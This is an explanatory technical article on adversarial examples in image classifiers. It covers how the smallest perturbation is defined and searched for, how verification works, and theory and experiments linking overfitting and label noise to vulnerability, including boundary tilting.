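# Adversarial examples, overfitting, and combinatorial search for the smallest perturbation

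## Adversarial examples, fitted regions and the search problem

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph as a dog, but labels it as an aeroplane after a change too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) reported that networks were still far less robust than human vision and that there was no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

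One question is whether adversarial examples exist because the network overfitted its training data or for some other reason. Another is how close an attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, comes to finding the smallest change that would work. These questions are connected because most of the evidence about causes comes from examples that particular attacks found. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that two attacks on the same network can find examples with very different properties.

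### Scores, margins and the size of a change

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers. For CIFAR-10, a much-used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072: 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network turns the list into one score per class, and its label for x is the class with the highest score. The margin measures how safely the correct class wins:

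> margin(x) = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

If a picture of a cat gets 5.1 for cat, 3.9 for dog and 0.2 for truck, the margin is 1.2. Suppose a perturbation, written δ, lowers the cat score by 0.6 and raises the dog score by 0.7. The margin is now −0.1, so the network labels the picture as a dog.

To call a perturbation small, one needs a norm, a rule that gives δ a single size. Three are common:

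- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number.
- The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The L∞, L2 and L1 norms rank perturbations very differently. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 has size 0.031 in L∞, 1.74 in L2 and 96 in L1. Changing one number by 0.5 has size 0.5 in all three. The single change is sixteen times as large as the spread-out one under L∞, but less than a third as large under L2. "The smallest perturbation" therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified norm.

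The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of the perturbation an attacker may use. The most common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which Salvatore and colleagues also use. A small norm is only a proxy for a change that a person would not notice, but one that a computer can check.

### Two versions of the search

An attacker with a fixed budget looks for the worst margin within reach:

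> minimise margin(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here p names the norm, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. If the minimum is negative, an adversarial example exists within the budget. Alternatively, the attacker can drop the budget and look for the nearest failure:

> minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to margin(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The optimum is the minimum distortion of x. The condition allows a margin of zero because the nearest failure is at a tie between two labels. Szegedy and colleagues posed this version of the problem in the L2 norm, with a chosen wrong label as the target. They called the exact computation hard in general and used an approximation.

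An exact solver for the fixed-budget problem can also narrow down the minimum distortion. If it finds an adversarial example at 8/255 and shows that there is none at 4/255, the minimum distortion lies between them, and testing budgets in between narrows the range. The minimum distortion determines whether a given budget is large enough for an adversarial example, but not how much damage the worst perturbation within that budget does. So a near-optimal perturbation may be nearly as small as possible, or nearly as damaging as ε permits.

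Many attacks replace the margin with a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. This is convenient, but the loss and the margin are not equivalent. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with probability 0.40 and two rivals with 0.30 each, while a second leaves the correct class with 0.45 and one rival with 0.50. Cross-entropy is higher for the first (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second changes the predicted label.

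A linear classifier with two classes requires no search. Its margin is w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Under L∞, the worst perturbation moves each input value by ε against the sign of its weight, so the margin falls by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, the minimum distortion is the margin divided by that sum. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a margin of 1.2, it is 0.039, or about ten steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The most common kind of neural network is only piecewise linear, and the number of pieces makes the exact search hard.

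### Linear, decision and fitted regions

Each hidden unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through a ReLU, the function max(0, z). The ReLU is off when z is negative and on when z is positive. An input's activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. While the pattern stays fixed, each ReLU either always outputs zero or always passes its input through unchanged, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) surveys the consequences of this piecewise-linear structure.

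If an input consists of two numbers, input space can be pictured as a sheet of paper. Each first-layer unit is on to one side of a straight line across the sheet and off on the other. Second-layer units also have boundary lines, but these bend wherever they cross a line from the first layer. Together the lines cut the sheet into tiles with straight edges. If any class score is plotted as a height above the sheet, the surface is flat over each tile and has creases only along the edges. These tiles are the linear regions, and each is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern. With more input numbers, the regions are convex polyhedra. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) points out that two neighbouring patterns can give the same linear function, so the network may stay linear beyond the edge of a tile. Twenty ReLUs allow up to about a million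 patterns, and 300 allow more than 10⁹⁰, though many of these match no input.

A decision region, unlike a linear region, is the set of all inputs to which the network gives one label. It can span a vast number of linear regions, and a single linear region can contain parts of several decision regions. Having many linear regions doesn't imply that the inputs with each label form many separate patches. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) treats whether each label has one connected region as an open question, and tests this by looking for unbroken paths between two inputs with the same label.

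A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the difference. Let x be the strength of some faint texture in an image whose true class is A, with everything else held fixed, and let the margin of A over its only rival, B, be

> margin(x) = 1 − max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 3)

The network has three linear regions. Below 1, both ReLUs are off and the margin is a constant 1. From 1 to 3, only the first is on, and the margin falls as 2 − x. Above 3, both are on, and the margin rises as x − 4. The label changes at different points, 2 and 4, and the network outputs B between them and A outside them. The decision region for B therefore covers half of the middle linear region and part of the last one, and the decision region for A is in two parts.

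Neither kind of region is defined in terms of the training data. A fitted region, which is a looser notion, is a part of input space where particular training examples shaped the output, as opposed to a part that no training example constrained. The closest published definition is the "populated region set" in *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2022), which is the set of activation regions that contain at least one training example. (The paper calls activation regions "decision regions", in a different sense from the one above.) This set is easy to compute, but it is only a proxy for the fitted regions. Every training example adjusts weights that the network uses everywhere, so examples in neighboring regions can shape the output in a region that contains none.

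### Fitting the data, and fitting it too well

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on a set of labelled examples, the training set. Training error is the share of these examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training. A network overfits when it learns details of the training set that do not carry over to new data. Its test error is then usually well above its training error.

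Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the data, complicates the claim that adversarial examples come from overfitting. A network interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, and often this does not ruin test accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that deep networks reach almost zero training error despite label noise and still do well on ordinary test data, which is called "benign overfitting". In the claim about adversarial examples, "overfitting" may therefore mean either a gap between training and test error or the exact fitting of wrong labels, which can leave test error nearly unchanged.

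Ordinary test error also doesn't measure what an attacker can do. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within ε. Adversarial training is meant to raise it by attacking the training examples during training and updating the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. It minimises the average over examples of max L(x + δ, y), where L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the maximum is over all perturbations δ within ε.

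### Three explanations that are easy to confuse

Return to the texture example and its stretch of wrong answers between 2 and 4. Three different histories could have produced it.

Perhaps a training image at x = 3 was an A that someone had labelled B, and the network learned to fit the mistake. On this account, adversarial examples come from fitting noise. Vulnerability should rise with the number of wrong labels the network fits, and fall if someone corrects the wrong ones or stops training before the network fits them. Networks trained on separate samples, with separate mistakes, should mostly fail on different inputs.

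Or perhaps the training set had images at 0 and at 5 and nothing in between, and the dip is an accident of the random initial weights. Adversarial examples would then lie in parts of space that training left unconstrained. They should appear away from the training data, and test inputs far from any fitted region should be easier to attack. Adding training examples in the gaps would help, but cleaning the labels would not. Retraining from different random weights should move the failures around, though this is less certain because two networks of similar design may extrapolate into the same gap in the same way.

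The remaining possibility is that images with a texture strength near 3 tend to be Bs in new data as well as in the training set. The network learned a real pattern, and the attacker exploits it by adding the texture to an A, which a person still recognises as an A. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function g that assigns a number to an input. With two classes coded y = +1 and y = −1, g is useful if the average of y·g(x) is above zero, and robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation of each input. Features that are useful but not robustly useful are predictive but fragile. If networks rely on them, independently trained networks should learn many of the same ones, so an adversarial example for one network should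 often fool another. Correct labels and more data of the same kind would not remove the problem.

All three histories produce the same function, so telling them apart requires looking at the data or training again, not just examining the finished network's regions. The most informative experiment takes images that an attack has pushed towards a wrong class, labels them with that class, and trains a new network only on these images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains that the new network should do well on ordinary test images if the perturbations carry patterns that really do predict the class, but not if they only exploit quirks of the attacked network. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment with a standard attack, and the new networks did learn to classify ordinary images. When Nakkiran ran it with an attack designed to avoid shared patterns,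 the effect disappeared.

So the explanations do not exclude one another, and Ilyas and colleagues never said they did. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, expect quirks and predictive patterns to form a continuous spectrum. A single failure can also have more than one cause. A mislabelled image determines the network's answer at one point, but how far the error spreads may depend on how sparse the nearby data is. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add another explanation. They trace some vulnerability to networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so that changing one concept's representation disturbs others.

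### Finding one and proving there is none

Producing an adversarial example within ε of an input is enough to prove that one exists. Anyone can check it by measuring the perturbation and running the network once to read the label. The proof is equally valid whether the attacker found the example by a lucky guess or with an exact solver.

A failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists. In the texture network, the margin is flat at x = 0.5, so its slope is zero and an attack that follows the slope never leaves that starting point, however many steps it takes. With a budget of 2, it finds nothing, although every x above 2 and up to 2.5 is an adversarial example within the budget. This attack is a heuristic, meaning that it is not guaranteed to find the best answer, or any answer.

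Most robustness figures nonetheless rest on failed searches. Salvatore and colleagues note that a robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound. If a model misclassifies 430 of 1,000 test images, either before or after the attack, its robust accuracy is at most 57%, and a better attack could lower that figure. Likewise, the smallest perturbation an attack finds is an upper bound on the minimum distortion.

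Trying every perturbation is infeasible. Moving each of 3,072 numbers either up or down by exactly ε already gives about 10⁹²⁴ images, and the worst one may not be among them. A proof has to cover infinitely many inputs at once, and the texture network shows how this can be done. With a budget of 0.4 around x = 0.5, neither ReLU can switch on, so the margin is 1 throughout and no adversarial example exists. With a budget of 1, x can reach 1.5 and the first ReLU becomes unstable, meaning it can be on or off, so there are two cases to check. The margin is 1 when it is off and at least 0.5 when it is on, so the input is still safe. With a budget of 2, the "on" case reaches x = 2.5 and a margin of −0.5, so the same procedure finds an adversarial example instead of a proof.

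A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier, and it is complete if it always settles the question given enough time. With k unstable ReLUs, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases to check. Branch and bound reduces this number by computing a lower bound on the margin for a whole group of cases and discarding the group if the bound is positive. The bound is the minimum of a relaxation, an easier problem with some constraints loosened, so it is never higher than the true minimum. A negative bound is inconclusive, and the search must then split the group further. The on-or-off choices can also be written as whole-number variables in a mixed-integer program. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* that the natural relaxation of such a program drops the whole-number requirement.

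A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion, and a verifier gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds at a distance of 0.05 and a verifier rules out adversarial examples within 0.03, the minimum distortion is between 0.03 and 0.05.

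## How fitting wrong labels creates adversarial inputs

Fitting wrong labels is the most direct way for overfitting to create adversarial examples. Suppose an interpolating network has fitted a training photograph of a cat labelled as a dog. That photograph is then an adversarial example for any other cat photograph within ε of it, even one the network labels correctly. The argument requires only that the network fits the wrong label.

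Fitting wrong labels can create adversarial inputs without raising ordinary test error. Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the true label everywhere except at the mislabelled training points. Its test error is practically zero because a new input almost never coincides exactly with one of those points. But if a mislabelled point lies within ε of an input, an attacker can cause an error by moving the input to that point.

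### How much data the argument needs

The argument works only if mislabelled training points lie close to most inputs. The main theorem of Sanyal and colleagues gives a sufficient condition. Suppose there are K balls of radius ρ, possibly overlapping, such that:

- together they contain at least a share c₁ of the data distribution,
- each one contains at least a share c₂/K, where c₂ is no larger than c₁,
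- the true class is the same throughout each ball.

Draw m training examples and flip each label independently with probability η. If

> m ≥ (K / (η·c₂)) · ln(K/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at a budget of 2ρ. (Adversarial error is one minus robust accuracy.)

A single training example lands in a given ball and receives a wrong label with probability at least η·c₂/K. The chance that none of the m examples does so is at most (1 − η·c₂/K)ᵐ ≤ exp(−η·c₂·m/K), which is at most δ/K by the condition on m. Summing over the K balls shows that the chance that some ball has no mislabelled example is at most δ. If every ball has one, then every input in a ball is within 2ρ of a mislabelled example, because the ball's diameter is at most 2ρ. The true class is the same throughout the ball, so the wrong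 label that the network has fitted at that example is also wrong for the input.

Suppose 1,000 non-overlapping balls of diameter ε hold all the data, each containing one true class and 0.1% of the data. With 50,000 training points and 5% label noise, a ball receives 50 training points on average, of which 2.5 are mislabelled. The chance that it has no mislabelled point is about e^(−2.5), or 8%, so about 92% of balls contain at least one. An attacker with budget ε can therefore defeat any interpolating network on about 92% of inputs. With 1% label noise the figure is 39%, and with 0.1% it is 5%. The theorem requires more data, about 198,000 examples for δ = 0.05, because every ball must contain a mislabelled point.

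### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on a problem they called toy-MNIST. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random Gaussian noise to copies of these two images. They flipped a share η of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers. They then attacked the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back within a set limit whenever it goes too far. The attack ran for 400 steps and could change each pixel by at most 64/255 (an L∞ limit).

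Wrong labels were present at pixel-noise variances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but they did harm only where the noise was large enough for the network to fit them. At 0.1, the copies of each digit were so alike that the network could not give a few of them a different label. Its training error stayed high, and its test error and adversarial error stayed low. At 0.5, the network used the pixel noise to tell the copies apart and fitted every label. Test error rose, and adversarial error rose more. The result at 0.3 is the most striking, because adversarial error climbed rapidly once the network began to fit wrong labels, while test error remained very low.

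They also projected the activations just before the network's last layer onto two dimensions to see where the adversarial examples lay. Most were close to mislabelled training points with the same true class and the same wrong output. This fits the theory, although the theorem is about closeness in pixels, and points that are close in a late layer may not be close in pixels.

The pattern held on larger problems. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to varying shares of the full MNIST training set and of CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, and trained ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial error rose sharply as the share of random labels grew, while test error rose much more slowly.

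Still, test error did grow, and "benign" understates the harm in image networks trained with many random labels. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels lose a lot of validation accuracy as they fit more of the training set, while ResNets trained on the original labels do not. Wider networks lost less accuracy. Existing theory mostly doesn't cover this case. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes many more input dimensions than training examples, but CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training examples. The experiments therefore support the claim that fitting noise harms robustness more than accuracy, but not the claim that accuracy is usually unharmed.

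### Image space is too large for the theorem

The worked example assumed that a ball of diameter ε could hold 0.1% of the data, which is hard to believe for images. It is also doubtful that the data could be divided into balls that each contain only one class. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are not much farther apart than images of the same class.

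Their own theorem drops both assumptions. Choose any closed and bounded region C that holds a share μ(C) of the data, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If

> m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)·η)) · ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 at budget ρ. The factor of a quarter comes from two halvings. The proof keeps only the more common of the two true classes in C, and then discards the balls that hold too little data, which together contain at most half of what is left.

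The theorem requires a far larger N than the experiments used. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, with a budget of 0.2 in the L∞ norm, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires at least 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples if C is the whole space of possible images. Covering the space with five cubes of side 0.2 along each axis takes fewer cubes, but still 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. The experiments on MNIST showed a strong effect with about 50,000 examples.

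Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space, so a better choice of C would need fewer balls. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether this could close the gap. If the data had k effective dimensions, multiplying the budget by m should have the same effect as multiplying the noise rate by mᵏ. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment with DenseNet121, the adversarial error reached 80% with 70% label noise at a budget of 0.001, and with 10% label noise at a budget of 0.004. Quadrupling the budget thus had the same effect as multiplying the noise rate by seven, so 4ᵏ = 7 and k is about 1.4. Photographs vary in more than one or two ways, so proximity to mislabelled points, as measured in the theorem, can't account for how vulnerable that network was.

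A cleverer proof wouldn't help either, unless it assumed more about the data or the network. Paleka and Sanyal give a counterexample in which the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are nearly at right angles to each other, so a new input is far from every training point. For L2 budgets below 1/4, there is a classifier that fits every wrong label and whose adversarial error goes to zero as d grows, even with 1.01ᵈ training points (about 19 trillion at d = 3,072).

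Dimension matters in the same way when the task is to predict a number instead of a class. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) compared the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve under attack with the lowest achievable by methods that fit noisy training values exactly or nearly so. For small perturbation budgets r, interpolation adds a term of order n·rᵈ to the error, where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension. Up to a constant, this term is the number of training points that an attacker can expect to find within r of an input. Once that number reaches about one, more data no longer reduces the error, and as the number rises further, the error grows because the attacker can choose the worst of several fitted errors.

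More data can therefore make an interpolating method less robust, and Peng and Yang confirmed this in simulations with one input variable. When they raised the number of training points from 80 to 300, the adversarial error of a local smoothing method that passes through every training point rose from 1.233 to 2.246, while the error of an ordinary version fell from 0.191 to 0.121. They conclude that no change of architecture can make an interpolating network optimally robust. But the penalty they prove is severe only in low dimensions. With 50,000 examples and a budget of 8/255, n·rᵈ reaches one only if d is about three or less, ignoring constants. They also note that extra dimensions weaken the effect.

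### How one wrong label can do wider damage

The robust interpolators in these counterexamples are wrong only at isolated points. Whether a real network behaves this way depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

Paleka and Sanyal illustrate a harmful bias with data that lie along a line in a plane. A network with this bias surrounds each mislabelled point with a region of wrong labels shaped like a letter T standing on the line. The stem is so thin that test inputs, which all lie on the line, almost never fall inside it. The bar spreads out just above the line, so an attacker can reach it from any input underneath by moving that input slightly off the line. Each mislabelled point therefore makes inputs vulnerable even when they are much further from it along the line than the attacker's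 perturbation budget.

They looked for the same shape in trained networks, using 50 points in three dimensions, with the third coordinate varying far less than the other two. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until it fit every label, including the flipped ones. When the attacker could move points only within the plane where the third coordinate was zero, shifts of up to 0.04 changed the label only in small discs around the mislabelled points. When the attacker could also change the third coordinate, shifts of the same size changed the label almost everywhere in that plane. The experiment is tiny, but it shows the proposed mechanism occurring in a trained network. Paleka and Sanyal conjectured that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of training examples needed to guarantee a constant adversarial error grows only polynomially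 with the input dimension and the number of hidden units.

Restricting a model can make it more robust by preventing it from fitting wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues constructed a problem on the number line in which inputs lie close to whole numbers, and the true class depends on the binary digits of the nearest whole number. A model that uses only those digits must give all inputs near one number the same label, so it learns the majority label despite a few wrong ones and is both accurate and robust. A model made of arbitrary intervals can fit each wrong label with a tiny interval around that input. It then has no training error and no test error, but its adversarial error is at least 10% at any perturbation budget, given enough data.

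### Many small errors can add up

One can calculate how fitted noise spreads in linear regression, where the model predicts y as θ·x and θ is a list of weights. If x has more coordinates than there are training examples, many choices of θ fit every training value exactly. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest L2 norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) gives this standard fact as the reason most theory concentrates on that solution. An attacker who can move x by an L2 distance of α can shift the prediction by α times the L2 norm of θ by moving x along θ.

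A simplified case shows why fitting noisy labels can make the norm of a model's weights large. Suppose each input contains, besides its useful features, a component of length 1 that is at right angles to the corresponding component of every other input. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. To fit an error of size ξ in one training value, the model can put a weight of ξ on that example's component. A new input has nothing in that direction, so the weight doesn't affect its prediction. But with 10,000 training examples and typical errors of 0.1, these weights have a combined norm of √10,000 × 0.1 = 10. A perturbation of length 0.1 can then shift the prediction by 1, ten times the typical error in the training data.

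Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved a general version. Under the standard conditions for benign overfitting, and if the noise is not too small, the ordinary error of the smallest-norm solution goes to zero as the training set grows, but its adversarial error goes to infinity for any fixed perturbation size. This happens even though the true weights have a bounded norm and are robust. Without noise, the solution is the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, so its norm can't exceed that of the true weights and it stays robust. The growth in adversarial error therefore comes from fitting noise, not from having many parameters.

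This result avoids the difficulty with small balls. In the simplified case, a new input is at least √2 from every training input and the budget is only 0.1, so the attacker never gets near a training point with a wrong value. The attack works because thousands of small fitted errors all contribute to the change in the prediction. The result therefore supports overfitting as a cause in high dimensions better than the covering theorems do.

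Hao and Zhang showed that for ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, under some further conditions no penalty strength both keeps the adversarial error bounded and makes the ordinary error shrink about as fast as the interpolating solution's. They also extended the main result to two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the networks are very wide and their weights move so little in training that they behave almost like linear models. It is uncertain how far results from this regime apply to the networks people use in practice.

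Interpolation does not always have this effect, even in linear models. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved in 2023 that if the perturbations are moderate, adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit and still come close to the best possible ordinary and adversarial error. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own result, since it concerns data with little label noise.

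### Stopping before the network fits the noise

Early stopping reduced vulnerability in the toy-MNIST experiment. Sanyal and colleagues found that by iteration 20 the network classified the correctly labelled training images well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. It had far fewer adversarial examples at that stage than at iteration 160, when it had fitted all the wrong labels.

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves a matching result for very wide networks in a regression setting. With early stopping, their adversarial error shrinks at the best possible rate. If training continues until the networks fit noisy data exactly, their adversarial error diverges, although their ordinary error can still go to zero.

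A small experiment with real data supports this. Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing, over 100 random splits. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the median test error rose by 14% between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Under attack with a budget of 0.1, the median error more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. It was lowest at epoch 20, whereas the ordinary error was lowest at epoch 30. Choosing when to stop by ordinary validation error will therefore tend to make training run too long for robustness. Further training did less damage when the network used all seven predictors.

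Adversarial training can also keep a network from fitting some wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted all of the training labels. An adversarially trained one got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had randomised labels, so it must still have fitted more than four in five of the wrong labels. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) likewise finds that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorising them. This matters for robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test data falls as adversarial training continues.

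Avoiding memorisation also causes errors. A learning algorithm has difficulty distinguishing an unusual but correctly labelled cat from a labelling error, and Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend to misclassify such training images and the test images that resemble them. In their ResNet-50 experiments, training against L2 perturbations of size 1 lowered accuracy on unperturbed training images from 99.98% to 86.03% and on unperturbed test images from 95.25% to 81.62%.

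### Human errors and clean labels

Most of these experiments used labels that the researchers had flipped at random, and such errors are close to the worst kind. Paleka and Sanyal compared them with errors made by an attacker who mislabels whichever inputs will do the most damage. With twice the perturbation budget and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, random flips cause at least half as much adversarial error as the attacker's.

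Human labeling errors differ from random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For each dataset, they trained networks to fit the original labels, human labels, and labels with random errors at the same rate as the human ones. The human labels were the majority choice of three annotators for each image, and were wrong for about 9% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 40% in CIFAR-100. When all the networks were attacked with PGD, random errors had reduced robustness more than human errors on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

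The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal found that the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an image when trained without it. An unusual image has few neighbours, so fitting a wrong label there makes few other inputs vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal also proved that if half the data sits in a few dense clusters and half is spread over many sparse ones, an interpolating classifier can be almost fully robust when the errors are confined to the sparse clusters, but not when errors at the same overall rate are random.

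This is a serious problem for the view that wrong labels explain the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers. The human labels contained about 4,500 errors in a training set of 50,000 but barely changed the network's robustness. Random errors at the same rate did change it, so the test was sensitive enough to detect an effect. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but these errors in the original labels probably account for only a small part of the vulnerability.

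Sanyal and colleagues say that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, and they suspect that poorly chosen internal representations also make networks vulnerable. In one experiment, they trained a network on the 100 fine-grained classes of CIFAR-100 and then added up its scores within each broader category. At every perturbation size they tried, this network had lower adversarial error than one trained directly on the broad categories, even though they had not corrected any labels.

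## Where adversarial inputs lie relative to the training data

Wrong labels probably explain only a small part of why ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable, but a network can also fit correctly labelled data in a way that leaves it fragile. Where an adversarial input lies relative to the training data gives some evidence about whether the attack exploits a region the network fitted or one that no training example constrained.

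### Pockets in input space

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets", which are close to almost every image but so rare that random sampling hardly ever hits one. Their MNIST experiments are consistent with this idea. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits almost unreadable but still left about half of them correctly classified.

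They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative but gets every rational number wrong. Its test error is zero, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every input. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule. A ReLU network can't represent this rule, because the network has finitely many linear regions and its errors can't be scattered point by point.

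Szegedy and colleagues also checked whether the pockets depend on the training sample. They split MNIST's training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half, and trained a third on the second half. They then attacked one of the first two networks and enlarged the perturbations to about 0.1 per pixel. The other network trained on the same half misclassified 98% of the resulting images, and the network trained on the second half misclassified 43%. When they attacked the other network of the pair instead, the corresponding rates were 96% and 22%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3% of images.

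They concluded that adversarial examples are not just a result of overfitting to a particular training set. That seems right, but the gap between 98% and 43% suggests that the training sample matters a good deal. A network with a different architecture from the attacked one, trained on the same data, was easier to fool than a network with the same architecture trained on different data.

### Boundary tilting

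Tanay and Griffin proposed a way to explain adversarial examples without assuming that they lie in pockets. Training and test data occupy only a thin part of input space. A decision boundary can separate the classes well within that part and still run very close to the data just outside it, so a small perturbation that leaves that part can cross the boundary.

Two input values are enough to show how. Suppose one class sits at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1, with almost no variation in x₂. A linear classifier with weights (1, k) computes the score x₁ + k·x₂ and picks the class by its sign. At the point (1, 0) the score is 1 whatever k is. The L2 distance from that point to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

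> distance = 1 / √(1 + k²)

With k = 0 the distance to the boundary is 1, and with k = 10 it is about 0.10. For k = 10, the nearest point on the boundary is about (0.99, −0.10), so the attacker moves almost entirely along x₂, where the data hardly vary. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.001, its normal variation changes the score by about 0.01, and the classifier makes no errors on training or test data.

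Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average inputs of the two classes. In the example with k = 10, the angle is 84°. They showed that a large tilt can have little effect on the labels a classifier assigns. If the data follow a normal distribution and the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of inputs.

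Whether a tilt counts as overfitting depends on what caused it. If x₂ helps predict the class in new data, some tilt lowers test error, and the classifier has learned a real pattern. If the tilt only helps fit quirks of the training sample, it is overfitting. But if x₂ never varied in training, the training data did not affect k. The gradient for a linear model's weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent leaves the weight on an unused direction at its random starting value. The boundary could be just as tilted in this case, but because the training data did not constrain it.

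Tanay and Griffin deliberately produced adversarial examples caused by overfitting. They made images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier that maximises the gap between the classes, learned to ignore the left half. An attacker could change its classification only by turning the right half grey, which would make the image ambiguous to a person too. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, the SVM had a training error of 2.2% and its boundary tilted by only 3°. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, but its boundary tilted by 87° and barely visible, noise-like perturbations changed its classifications.

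The same thing happened with real digits, on the task of telling 3s from 7s in MNIST. Weakening the regularisation in seven steps raised the angle from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at intermediate settings. At the weakest settings, it rose while training error approached zero, and the weights shifted towards directions in which the images vary little. They never shifted towards directions in which the images don't vary at all, so the shift came from fitting the training data, not from the starting weights.

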